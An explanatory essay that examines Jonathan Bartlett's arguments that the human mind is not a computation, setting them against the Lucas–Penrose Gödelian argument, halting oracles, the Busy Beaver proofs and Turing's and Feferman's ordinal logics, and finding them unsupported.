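# Jonathan Bartlett's arguments that the human mind is not a computation

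## Gödel, Turing, and the case made by Lucas and Penrose

Jonathan Bartlett is a software engineer and author who argues that the human mind is not a computation. According to his biography in Mind Matters' *Will AI Replace Developers?* (2024), he writes software for McElroy Manufacturing's machines and directs the Blyth Institute, which works on the interplay of mathematics, philosophy, engineering and science. His textbooks include *Learn to Program with Assembly*, the subject of an interview in Mind Matters' *Jonathan Bartlett* (2021). He is also a senior fellow of the Walter Bradley Center, the arm of the Discovery Institute in Seattle that publishes Mind Matters. In Mind Matters' *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind* (2019), he argues that mind and machine differ in kind, so making computers faster will not enable them to match human thought. He has modelled the mind as a halting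 oracle (an imagined device that correctly determines whether any computer program will ever stop), and he has argued that computers only derive theorems from axioms, or starting assumptions, that humans supply.

Both arguments rely on two theorems from the 1930s, Alan Turing's about what programs can decide and Kurt Gödel's about what can be proved from axioms. Decades before Bartlett, the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to reach the same conclusion from the same theorems.

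### The halting problem

In 1936 Turing described an idealised computer that follows a fixed, finite program and has unlimited time and memory. Logicians call it a Turing machine, and they call a task computable if some Turing machine can carry it out. Neural networks, parallel processors and machine learning make many tasks faster, but they do not make any new tasks computable, as the Warsaw philosopher Stanisław Krajewski (2020) points out in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*.

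The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. Running the program and waiting is enough if it does stop. If it is still running after a year, though, it might stop tomorrow or never. No program gets the answer right in every case, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program P and any input, and always answers correctly, "stops" or "runs forever".
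2. Use H to write a second program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out what P does when its input is P's own text. Then D does the opposite. On the answer "stops", D goes into an endless loop; on the answer "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. Either way H is wrong about D.
4. H could have been any program, so no program decides every halting question correctly.

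Another decider may well be right about D, but it will fail on a different program built from that decider in the same way. The result therefore does not produce a program for which nobody can ever determine whether it halts.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a program can check. Its theorems are the statements that follow from the axioms by the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent system proves every statement.

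Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, concerns any formal system S that is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, roughly the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. For each such S there is an arithmetical statement G, the Gödel sentence of S, that is true although S cannot prove it. Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, which let him write a claim about numbers that holds exactly when that very claim has no proof in S. Suppose S did prove G. Then S could also verify that this proof exists, which contradicts G, and S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore has no proof of G, and so G is true. (Consistency alone does not stop S from proving the negation of G. For that Gödel needed a somewhat stronger condition, which excludes certain false theorems.)

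The second theorem, which needs slightly more arithmetic, is that a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas (2003) outlines a short proof in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, the text of a 1990 talk. One can carry out the reasoning of the first theorem inside S, which yields a proof in S of the conditional "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove "S is consistent", it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out. Much of the later dispute depends on that conditional.

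For a sound system S, meaning one that proves only truths, the first theorem follows from the halting problem. Statements of the form "program P stops on input x" translate into arithmetic. Suppose that S proved, for every P and x, either that statement or its negation. A program could then settle any halting question by listing the proofs of S until it found a proof of one or the other, and because S is sound, the answer would always be correct. No such program exists, so for some P and x, S proves neither statement, although one of them is true. The true one is that P never stops on x, because if P did stop, S could prove it by writing out the run step by step.

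### Lucas's argument and Penrose's changes

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, took the first theorem to refute mechanism, the view that a machine could in principle do everything a mind does. His argument comes down to five steps:

1. A machine has a definite, finite stock of operations and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
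2. A machine that models a mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, and it must be consistent, since an inconsistent machine would assert anything whatever.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot produce the Gödel sentence of S as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
5. So this machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind, and since the same reasoning applies to any machine, none is.

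Giving the machine its Gödel sentence as an extra axiom is an obvious repair, but it makes a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas also considered a machine with a routine for adding Gödel sentences without end. The theorem applies to that machine too, because some finite rule has to generate the list. He pictured the dispute as a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and Lucas then points to something it cannot do. He needed only one difference between minds and machines, however trivial, and did not claim that minds are better than machines, which he expected to outdo people in many respects.

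Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using the halting problem in place of Gödel's theorem. Lucas (2003) notes in *The Gödelian Argument* that Penrose applied it to the combined work of all mathematicians, whereas Lucas had considered one reasonably numerate person. To see how the halting version works with the program D, suppose H is now a procedure that never gives a wrong answer about halting but sometimes gives none. When D runs on its own text, either answer from H would be wrong, as before, so H gives no answer and D waits for one forever. Anyone who trusts H can therefore see that D never stops, but H cannot report it.

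Two replies from 1990, which Lucas quotes, weaken this argument. R. W. Kentridge pointed out that one can easily modify H to give the missing answer and do just as well as we do. Adina Roskies added that Penrose had confused solving one instance of a noncomputable problem with solving all of them. Only solving all of them would require something beyond computation.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gives a version that does not need Lucas's opponent. Jason Megill summarises it in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, following the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose a formal system F captures everything a certain mathematician can establish. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so on this supposition F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She can therefore conclude that the Gödel sentence of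 F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, although it is supposed to contain everything she can conclude on that assumption. Penrose held that this contradiction shows that no F captures her reasoning. He then looked for a physical source of this ability in quantum processes inside cells. That proposal needs separate evidence, and it would lose most of its motivation if the logical argument failed.

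Chalmers thought the weak point was the mathematician's claim to know that she is sound, and argued that this claim leads to contradiction by itself. Drew McDermott objected that actual mathematicians make mistakes, citing Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such slips by their own standards, and that only what they regard as "unassailably" true has to be sound. McDermott found the term too vague to support the argument, which seems right. Kempe's proof presumably looked unassailable to the people who accepted it, and they had no separate way to tell it from a valid one.

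### Knowing that a machine is consistent

Hilary Putnam raised the best-known objection when Lucas first tried the argument on him. A person who follows Gödel's proof learns that if S is consistent, then G is true, but S can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, as step 4 requires, the person must also know that S is consistent, and Gödel's proof does not establish that.

We may have other grounds for knowing that some systems are consistent. Lucas cites Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. But Gentzen used principles from outside Peano arithmetic, which must also be consistent. The logician George Boolos suggested that we may be in the same position with today's standard set theory as Gottlob Frege was with his own system in 1902, just before Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in it. Less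 familiar systems are even harder to judge. Krajewski gives the example of NF, a set theory proposed by W. V. Quine, whose consistency was an open question when Krajewski wrote in 2020. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw proved it consistent in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. In the 87 years between Quine's proposal and that proof, anyone could follow Gödel's argument about NF, but following it didn't help anyone decide whether NF's Gödel sentence was true.

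Lucas's main reply is that a mechanist who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be ready to vouch for its consistency. The mind can then accept the missing premise on the mechanist's word. If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether the machine would affirm its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and is ruled out as a model of the mind. If it would not, there is something it cannot prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

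This does not help him much. A system fails to prove its Gödel sentence exactly when it is consistent, so the second question is equivalent to the first. No program can sort the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones, so a mechanist who could always do it would already have the non-mechanical power that Lucas wants to establish. If the mechanist can do it only sometimes, Lucas's argument rules out only some machines.

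Krajewski develops the point with a theorem. Suppose a rule answers each consistent machine with a statement that the machine does not produce, and let A be the set of all the answers. If the rule is computable, some machine M produces exactly A. If A were consistent, M would be a consistent machine, and the rule would have to answer it with a statement outside A. But every answer is in A, so A is inconsistent, and anyone who follows a computable rule of this kind for every consistent machine ends up accepting a contradiction. Lucas can avoid this by denying that he follows a computable rule. He did say in 1996 that the mind improvises, inventing new notations by ingenuity where the old ones run out. That may be true, but relying on it here assumes the conclusion he set out to prove.

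### Inconsistent and fallible minds

Putnam also suggested that people might simply be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so step 3 fails for it. Lucas granted that everyone contradicts themselves sometimes, but called these lapses mistakes. He argued that we drop a contradiction when we notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would keep it and go on to assert anything at all. This answer works against an obvious inconsistency but much less well against a hidden one. Frege's system was inconsistent even though he did not assert that 0 = 1. A machine that reasoned by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, could also be inconsistent and still selective in what it asserted.

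Eric Holloway, another fellow of the Walter Bradley Center, took up the objection in a 2020 Mind Matters essay, *Math Shows Why the Mind Is Not Just a Formula*. He finds it strange that an ability to be wrong should lead us to be right, and he cites a 1984 result by the mathematician Leonid Levin which, he says, shows that adding randomness only makes Gödel's problem worse. Even if a machine that uses randomness has no better prospect than any other of reaching all the truths of arithmetic without error, the objection still stands. A machine can contradict itself while following fixed rules, so inconsistency doesn't require randomness. More importantly, the critics doubt that people reach truths beyond any machine, so they don't claim that error is what makes this possible. Levin's result would count against them only if humans could decide every Gödel sentence correctly, and Holloway offers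 no evidence that they can.

Turing had made a related point in a 1947 lecture, where he observed that the theorems apply only to machines that never err and leave open how much intelligence a fallible machine might show. Lucas answers that Gödel's theorem still applies to a fallible machine that corrects itself, because it does so by rules, and those rules define a formal system. Putnam disagreed in 1995. He argued that mathematicians sometimes change their minds about what they have proved, so a program that simulates them must be free to do the same, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. The theorem concerns lists from which no statement is ever withdrawn. If a program can retract statements, there may be no program that could list exactly the statements it ultimately keeps. Putnam's argument is stronger than Lucas's, at least if the aim is to model working mathematicians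 and not an ideal of them.

In 1950 Turing added that a person who outdoes one machine has scored only a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once. Lucas fairly replied that mechanism requires some single machine that matches the mind, so it would be enough to beat whichever machine someone names. But he may not be able to beat a machine without first knowing that it is consistent.

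### Machines that cannot recognise themselves

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that we might be consistent machines and never find out which ones. To write down a machine's Gödel sentence, one has to know and understand its program, and a human mind's program might be far too complicated for that. Lucas first replied that he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers. He also complained that a mechanist who will not say which machine he has in mind has made no real claim. This is reasonable as a rule of debate, but it does not rule out the unnamed machine's existence.

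Penrose tried to close the gap by arguing that any such program would be knowable in principle. Krajewski, following Putnam, replies that someone can have a complete printout of a program and still have no idea what it does, as happens with large commercial software. He imagines a colony of robots on the Moon that evolves for many generations until it produces one, Luke, whose mathematical powers exactly match those of Lucas. Neither could establish that the other was consistent, and Luke would have as much reason as Lucas to think himself superior. Krajewski holds that the Gödelian argument does support a more modest claim, that no machine we can both fully understand and prove consistent is equivalent to us in arithmetic.

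In 1962, C. H. Whiteley objected to Lucas's argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted it, but if he doesn't, it is true and anyone else can say so. He therefore has a blind spot much like the one he found in machines, yet nobody concludes that other people's minds differ in kind from his. A defender can answer that Whiteley's sentence is not arithmetic. Lucas remarked that one can dismiss the liar's "This statement is untrue" as viciously self-referential, whereas Gödel's coding blocks that response. This weakens the analogy, but it still shows that an outsider can assert a truth the subject cannot without being a different kind of thing.

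### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture that remained unpublished until 1995, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems, which concern whether equations have whole-number solutions. If the arithmetic that humans can ever establish matches the output of some consistent machine, then that machine's Gödel sentence is a truth no human will ever prove, and it can be written as the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solution. If no machine's output matches, the first alternative holds.

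By most accounts, Lucas's included, Gödel believed the first alternative but did not think his theorems were enough to prove it. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that no one had ruled out a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition, and that people might even discover one, though they could never prove the equivalence. The conclusion of Lucas and Penrose follows from the either/or only if no such problem lies beyond human reach, and neither theorem gives any reason to believe that.

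The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Lucas–Penrose argument as still very controversial, but there is much less controversy among mathematical logicians. Krajewski reports that their dominant view is that the argument fails. Boolos wrote in 1995 that it had won "little credence", and Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". The philosopher Wesley Wrigley also rejects Penrose's version in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*. Lucas took some comfort from his critics' disagreement about where the mistake lies. Some say that we may be consistent machines without knowing it, and others that we may be inconsistent ones. But a mind is either consistent or not, and the argument fails in both cases. Not all of Bartlett's allies rely on the argument. William Dembski, in *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, argues that AI is unlikely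 ever to match human intelligence, and he sets Gödel's theorem aside at the outset.

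## Bartlett's model of the mind as a halting oracle

Lucas's argument is weakened by the fact that people cannot always tell whether a formal system is consistent. Consistency is a halting question, because a program can go through a system's proofs one by one and stop if it reaches a contradiction. The system is consistent exactly when this program runs forever. A mind that could answer every halting question would therefore have the premise Lucas was missing. Bartlett's model of the mind includes this ability, so it would repair Lucas's argument if there were good evidence for the model.

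### Oracle machines

Turing introduced oracles in his doctoral thesis, which he published in 1939. He imagined an ordinary program with one extra operation, which queries a device called an oracle and gets the correct answer in a single step. The program can use this operation at any point, and it can use the answer to choose its next query. Turing did not explain how an oracle might work, except to say that it could not be a machine.

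An oracle for halting questions would be useful to mathematicians. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If the oracle answers that this program never stops, the conjecture is true, so a single question settles infinitely many cases.

A halting oracle can correctly tell whether any ordinary program halts, but no program that uses the oracle can do the same for all programs that use it. The proof that no ordinary program can decide every halting question also applies to programs that consult an oracle. Deciding whether those programs halt would take a stronger oracle, and programs using that oracle would have the same limit.

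Others connected oracles with the mind before Bartlett. In a 2012 talk, listed on MERLOT as *The Problem of Modelling the Mathematical Mind*, Penrose suggested that Turing was apparently trying to model the mathematical mind in a way that escaped Gödel's theorems. Penrose proposed a "cautious oracle" as a more human version, then argued that even this does not capture all of human understanding.

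### Bartlett's proposal

Bartlett presented his model in "Using Turing Oracles in Cognitive Models of Problem-Solving", a paper in Bartlett, Halsmer and Hall's *Engineering and the Ultimate* (2014). The Blyth Institute's press published the collection, which is about the idea that engineering depends on truths no formula captures. In a model of this kind, an ordinary program would carry out the routine steps of solving a problem. The oracle would stand for insight, in which someone sees an answer without a procedure for reaching it.

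Holloway summarised the proposal in Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* in 2018. He is a sympathetic reader, since he and Bartlett edited the Blyth Institute's journal together, according to Mind Matters' *The Human Mind from a Computer Science Perspective*. He describes the oracle as non-mechanical, but he mentions no experiment or other evidence from Bartlett's paper and devotes most of his article to an objection.

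The objection is that people cannot do this. Anyone can write a program that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and stops if it finds one, but nobody can say whether the program will stop, because that would settle the conjecture. If the model is that people have a full halting oracle, this refutes it.

### Partial halting oracles

Holloway replies that there is a range of possibilities between an ordinary program and a full halting oracle. No program can answer all the halting questions that a full oracle can. Removing one question still leaves a set that no program can answer in full, and even removing infinitely many can leave such a set. Holloway calls a device that answers one of these smaller sets a partial halting oracle, and he thinks people might be like that.

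The mathematics is right. Suppose we keep only the halting questions about programs whose text has an even number of characters. Adding a space to a program changes its length without changing what it does, so anyone who could answer all the remaining questions could answer the original ones too. But answering even infinitely many halting questions is not enough to make something a partial halting oracle, because ordinary programs can do that too.

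To outdo every program at judging whether programs stop, a person would have to recognise programs that run forever, since a computer can identify those that stop by running them. Suppose a computer can generate a list that includes every non-stopping program the person can recognise and no program that stops. The computer can then match the person by running the program in question while generating the list, and answering when the program either stops or appears on the list. The person is therefore a partial halting oracle in Holloway's sense only if no such list exists.

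Such a list always exists for a finite collection, because someone can write the collection down. People have only ever answered finitely many halting questions, so no record of their successes can show that they do something no program could. A lookup table is a poor theory of how people think, but it is enough to show that the record does not rule out programs, and better theories of thought may be programs too. The record does not rule out an oracle either, so the choice depends on which explanation is better. Holloway says he is relying on inference to the best explanation.

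His example is a search for "Facegramizon", an imaginary program that would be hugely successful. Someone who didn't want to invent it could describe the wanted result and have a computer try every possible program until one produces it. Many of those programs never stop, so a computer that tried them one at a time would get stuck. It can avoid this by running many programs in turn, a few steps each, but that is very slow. An oracle would speed up the search by ruling out all the programs that never stop, and a partial oracle would rule out some of them. Holloway concludes that a fast search can be evidence that an oracle is involved.

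But ordinary programs can also recognise and discard many programs that never stop, so a faster search is only weak evidence of a halting oracle. A full oracle would be easier to detect, because it would let people write software in a way that nobody does now. A programmer could ask it whether a search among programs whose code begins with 0 would ever succeed, set the first digit accordingly, and then do the same for each later digit. This would produce a program a million binary digits long in about a million questions, even if the programmer had no idea how the software should work.

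### The fifth Busy Beaver value

A better test is a large set of halting questions that people have tried to answer completely. The mathematician Tibor Radó provided one in 1962 with the Busy Beaver game. It uses Turing machines that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape, which starts with only 0s. At each step, a machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually stops. Once we know S(n), we can settle the halting question for every n-state machine, because one still running after S(n) steps will run forever.

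The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record required showing that every other five-state machine either never stops or stops within that many steps. Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do this, but an online collaboration did in 2024. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe the proof, which they checked with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

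There are about 16.7 trillion ways to write a five-state machine. Many are copies of one another with the states renamed, or differ only in instructions they never reach. Removing these duplicates leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 stop and 133,005,895 run forever.

Most of the machines that run forever fall into a loop, either repeating an earlier configuration exactly or repeating it further along the tape. For many of the rest, the proof uses a set of configurations with three properties: it contains the starting configuration, every step from a configuration in the set leads to another one in the set, and no configuration in it is a stopping one. A machine with such a set can never stop. Blanchard and colleagues give this approximate breakdown:

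| How the proof settles the machines | Number of machines |
|---|---|
| A program runs them briefly and finds a loop or a stop | 175,373,810 |
| A program builds a suitable set from short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
| A program builds a suitable set from repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
| A program runs them for longer until they stop | 183 |
| A program checks a suitable set supplied in advance | 40 |
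| The machine reduces to another one with a proof | 24 |
| Individual proof | 13 |

General-purpose programs therefore settled all but 77 machines, or about one in 2.4 million, without machine-specific help. Each program is partial, meaning that it can answer "unknown" as well as "stops" or "runs forever". When one answers "unknown", the next is run.

The 13 machines with individual proofs are the best place to look for something special about people. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another, Skelet #17, was among 43 unsolved machines that Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, listed in 2003. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, proved that it never stops by treating its behaviour as rules for changing a list of numbers. The Coq version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

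These proofs took ingenuity, but they don't look like answers from an oracle, which would have come at once. People took 35 years to get from discovering the champion machine to proving that nothing beats it, and hundreds of them took part in the final effort. They also gave reasons that a computer can check. A program that generated every possible Coq proof in turn would eventually reach this one, so a computation can produce the result. Such a program would be hopelessly slow, which leaves open how people found the proof so much faster, but being faster than a blind search does not require an oracle.

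### Six states

People have not yet determined whether some six-state machines halt. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, one contributor's list still had 1,303 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, or 608 after grouping equivalent ones. The best-known is Antihydra, whose behaviour can be described with simple arithmetic. The sequence starts at 8, and each number n is followed by 3n/2 if n is even or (3n − 1)/2 if n is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

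Almost everyone who has studied Antihydra expects it to run forever, but nobody has proved that it does. If the numbers behave like coin tosses, the chance that it ever stops is about 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million. For another six-state machine, the same kind of reasoning gives a 3/5 chance that it runs forever and a 2/5 chance that it stops. Nobody knows which it will do, or even has a good guess.

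So people do well only where they have a proof or a method. A defender of partial oracles can say that the human oracle doesn't cover Antihydra, which is possible, but then the theory fits any result. To test it, someone would have to say in advance which halting questions people can answer and why no program could answer them all.

Programs have also taken over more of this work. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reported a clear rise in solved six-state machines in September, largely because contributors were using AI solvers. The August issue reported that a contributor using Anthropic's Claude had proved that the four-state value of the "beeping" Busy Beaver is 32,779,478. This function, which Scott Aaronson introduced in 2020, concerns the last time a machine enters a chosen state, and no program can compute all its values even with a halting oracle. If solving one case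 of a problem took the power to solve all of them, this proof would have required something stronger than a halting oracle.

### Holloway's infinite table

Holloway returned to the subject in a 2021 Mind Matters dialogue, *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem*. He admits that he once wrongly thought he could work out whether any program stops by watching it carefully enough. He still thinks people are probably better at this than algorithms, because programmers routinely write complex software that has to stop when it should, even though it is very hard to prove formally that even simple programs will.

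This is weaker evidence than it looks, because programmers write their own programs rather than judging arbitrary ones. They usually choose forms that make it easy to see that the program will stop, such as a loop that runs a fixed number of times. Sometimes they choose badly and the software hangs.

The sceptic in the dialogue then applies the halting problem to Holloway, using a program that consults him about whether it will halt and then does the opposite of what he says. Holloway cannot answer correctly, so he seems to be in the same position as a computer. He replies by describing an infinite table that lists whether each ordinary program halts. An algorithm with access to this table would be a halting oracle, but it too would answer incorrectly if a program consulted it and did the opposite. A person's failure to answer correctly in such a case therefore does not show that the person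 lacks access to the table.

He is right about that, so the sceptic's objection fails, but this gives no reason to think that people have access to the table. The dialogue then argues that if people solved the halting problem better than every algorithm, they would need an infinite source of information, and that since nothing physical could be infinite in this way, they would have to be in contact with a non-physical realm. The sceptic calls the first premise "a bit of a questionable premise", and no finite record could establish it. The step to a non-physical realm is also doubtful. Penrose, for one, thought that a non-computable ability could come from physics.

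### Ewert's alternative

Winston Ewert, a programmer who did his graduate work with Robert Marks at Baylor University, draws the opposite conclusion from the same limits. In a February 2025 interview, Mind Matters' *Dr. Winston Ewert*, he sets consciousness aside and argues that human problem-solving could be a very sophisticated algorithm. He calls people "partial halting detectors" because they can tell whether some programs stop but not others, which is also true of any algorithm that attempts the task. In the Busy Beaver game, he says, people worked out the values for very short programs and then "fizzled out", as one would expect if they were reaching the limits of their own algorithm. He also thinks his colleagues should compare people with any algorithm that could exist, not just with current ones.

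This fits the evidence better than a partial oracle does. Ewert, however, does not think the algorithm arose naturally. In a 2023 chapter, excerpted in Ewert's *Programmer*, he argues that an accurate halting detector can come only from a more powerful one. He infers that people will never build an AI that matches them, and that no AI will build a better one. He also infers that natural selection could not have produced the human mind, since it is a much simpler process. He concludes that the chain of ever more powerful detectors must end in a non-computational intelligence that has no trouble with the halting problem. According to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, he accepts that this reading of Turing's theorem is his own.

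The theorem does not support Ewert's claim that greater power must come from above. Kentridge's reply to Penrose applies here too. Given any detector that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer, a short program can construct the contrary program built from that detector and add the missing answer, "runs forever". The new detector is also never wrong, and it answers one more question. An AI system could do this to its own detector repeatedly. Ewert says in the interview that one can always extend a detector by adding patterns, but he does not explain how this fits with his claim.

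Bartlett could reply that one extra answer is a trivial gain. That is true, and the construction does not show that evolution or AI research can produce large gains, but his argument requires all such gains to be impossible. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets a related limit, since a consistent system cannot prove the consistency of a stronger system that includes it. But the theorem does not prevent a system from building a stronger one, and natural selection did not depend on a proof that the minds it produced were reliable.

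## Bartlett's 2019 argument that humans supply axioms and computers derive theorems

A formal system can be made stronger only by adding an axiom that it could not already prove. Bartlett's other argument is that only people can supply such axioms. He made it in "Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind", a February 2019 essay for Mind Matters replying to a reader who had asked why the site was still sceptical after so many advances in AI. He considered only cognitive ability, not consciousness or emotion.

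### The argument

Bartlett defines an axiom as a foundational truth that its own system cannot prove, and a theorem as a truth we can know because it follows from axioms. "Computers are exclusively theorem generators," he writes, "while humans appear to be axiom generators." His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers derive theorems far faster than people do, but they cannot establish axioms, and no increase in speed changes this.
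2. The halting problem is an example. A programmer can make a computer recognise certain traits of programs that stop or run forever, but each trait is an axiom that the programmer has put in.
3. AI researchers find more powerful axioms over time. One generation may start from A, B and C, and the next may find D, E and F, from which A, B and C follow as theorems.
4. This cannot end in a "super-axiom" from which all the others follow. Bartlett says that the reasoning behind the halting problem rules one out.
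5. The gap between axioms and theorems is essentially the gap between second-order logic, which speaks of all sets or properties of things, and first-order logic, which speaks only of the things themselves. Computers handle second-order statements by picking out some of them and reducing those to first-order ones.
6. Computers probably break down at infinity. Bartlett challenges the reader to imagine how a program could establish that the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) are well-ordered, which means that every non-empty set of them has a least member.

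Bartlett doesn't mention Gödel, Lucas or Penrose, and his argument differs from theirs. He doesn't need to examine a particular machine, as Lucas does to recognise that its Gödel sentence is true. Bartlett contrasts a computer's fixed axioms with the growing supply of axioms that humans provide, so he has to show that this supply eventually exceeds that of every possible program.

Gödel came closer to this idea than Lucas did. In a 1972 note discussed in Sieg's *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (2020), Gödel wrote that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", and suggested that it might keep finding stronger axioms about infinite sets. But he conceded that this was not yet a well-defined procedure, and that making it one would take a substantial advance in our understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics.

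### A program that adds axioms

In one sense, computers produce only theorems. Gödel remarked that a formal system can be defined as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas, so whatever a program prints is a theorem of the system that describes that program. This is true by definition, and would also be true of people if their mathematics were computable. It does not mean that a program can print only what follows from the axioms it started with.

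A short program can start with Peano arithmetic and add the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on forever. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, every added statement is true, and by Gödel's second theorem the system it was added to cannot prove it. Each statement is therefore an axiom by Bartlett's definition, so the program supplies infinitely many axioms.

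The added axioms are also reasonable, since, as *Truth and Turing* puts it, nobody would work in Peano arithmetic while believing it inconsistent. Bartlett could answer that a programmer supplied the rule for making the new axioms. That is true, but people also get their ways of thinking from heredity and teaching, and a rule's origin doesn't determine what it can produce.

Much the same is true of the traits in step 2. A programmer can give a computer one general instruction, to search all the proofs of standard set theory for a proof that a given program never stops. The computer can then find particular reasons that nobody gave it, including any trait that can be proved reliable in set theory.

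### Every machine and some truth

Step 4 is correct if "all the others" means all the truths of arithmetic. No program can list a set of true axioms that together prove all these truths, because it could then settle every halting question. But any finite list of axioms has a trivial super-axiom, which joins them all with "and". People have only ever written down finitely many axioms and rules for generating axioms, and a single program could list everything these yield.

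Bartlett's argument also fails because it requires a truth that people can reach but every program misses. The theorem is that every program that prints only truths of arithmetic misses some truth, but the missed truth can differ from program to program. Similarly, every library lacks some book, but there need not be a book that every library lacks. No truth of arithmetic is missed by every program, because for any truth one can write a program that prints it.

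Any collection of truths that no program could produce would have to be infinite. Bartlett would have to show that people, given unlimited time, could produce such a collection without also producing falsehoods. The theorem is only about programs, so it provides no evidence that people could do this.

### Turing's ordinal logics

Bartlett's argument is strongest on the question of how long a program can keep adding axioms. The program described above has a stage for each natural number. One can then combine the axioms of all those stages into a single system, called stage ω, and add the statement that this system is consistent to get stage ω + 1. The stage labels are ordinals, numbers that mark positions in a sequence, including positions that come after infinitely many others.

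In his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, which also introduced oracles, Turing asked whether such a sequence would eventually solve every problem. He showed that, in a sense, it would for statements of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. Goldbach's conjecture is one example. If such a statement is true, some version of stage ω + 1 proves it.

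There are different versions because the consistency statement refers to a program that lists the system's axioms, and many programs list the same axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a simple form of the trick behind Turing's proof. Applied to Goldbach's conjecture, it works like this:

1. Write a program that prints the axioms of Peano arithmetic while testing 4, 6, 8 and so on. If it ever finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it prints "0 = 1" as a further axiom.
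2. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program prints the axioms of Peano arithmetic and nothing else.
3. Add a new axiom, which states that the system listed by this program is consistent.
4. A counterexample to the conjecture would make that system inconsistent, so the new axiom implies the conjecture.

Nobody could be sure of the new axiom without already knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true, even though the axiom looks like a harmless statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Turing made the same point about Fermat's last theorem, which was then unproved, and said that this made his completeness theorem "of no value".

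In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman proved a much more general result by replacing the consistency statements with stronger axioms, roughly that whatever the system proves about numbers is true. With these axioms, every truth of arithmetic has a proof at some stage of the sequence. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give new proofs of this and work out how far the sequence has to go for statements of different complexity.

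The circularity remains, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising a suitable stage is at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true. Some single routes through the stages even yield every truth of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains that identifying such a route is harder than identifying those truths.

This makes Bartlett's claim precise. Deriving theorems at each stage is mechanical, and so is writing down the next axiom once someone has chosen a program to describe the stage. But no program can pick out all the legitimate descriptions and no others. Turing assigned this choice to "intuition", meaning spontaneous judgments that do not result from conscious reasoning. If people could always choose correctly, they would be doing something no computer can do.

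There is little sign that they can. Turing wrote that intuitive judgments are "often but by no means invariably correct". Mathematicians easily recognise simple descriptions, but a program can be right about many of those too. Mathematicians don't know the answer in cases like the Goldbach one above.

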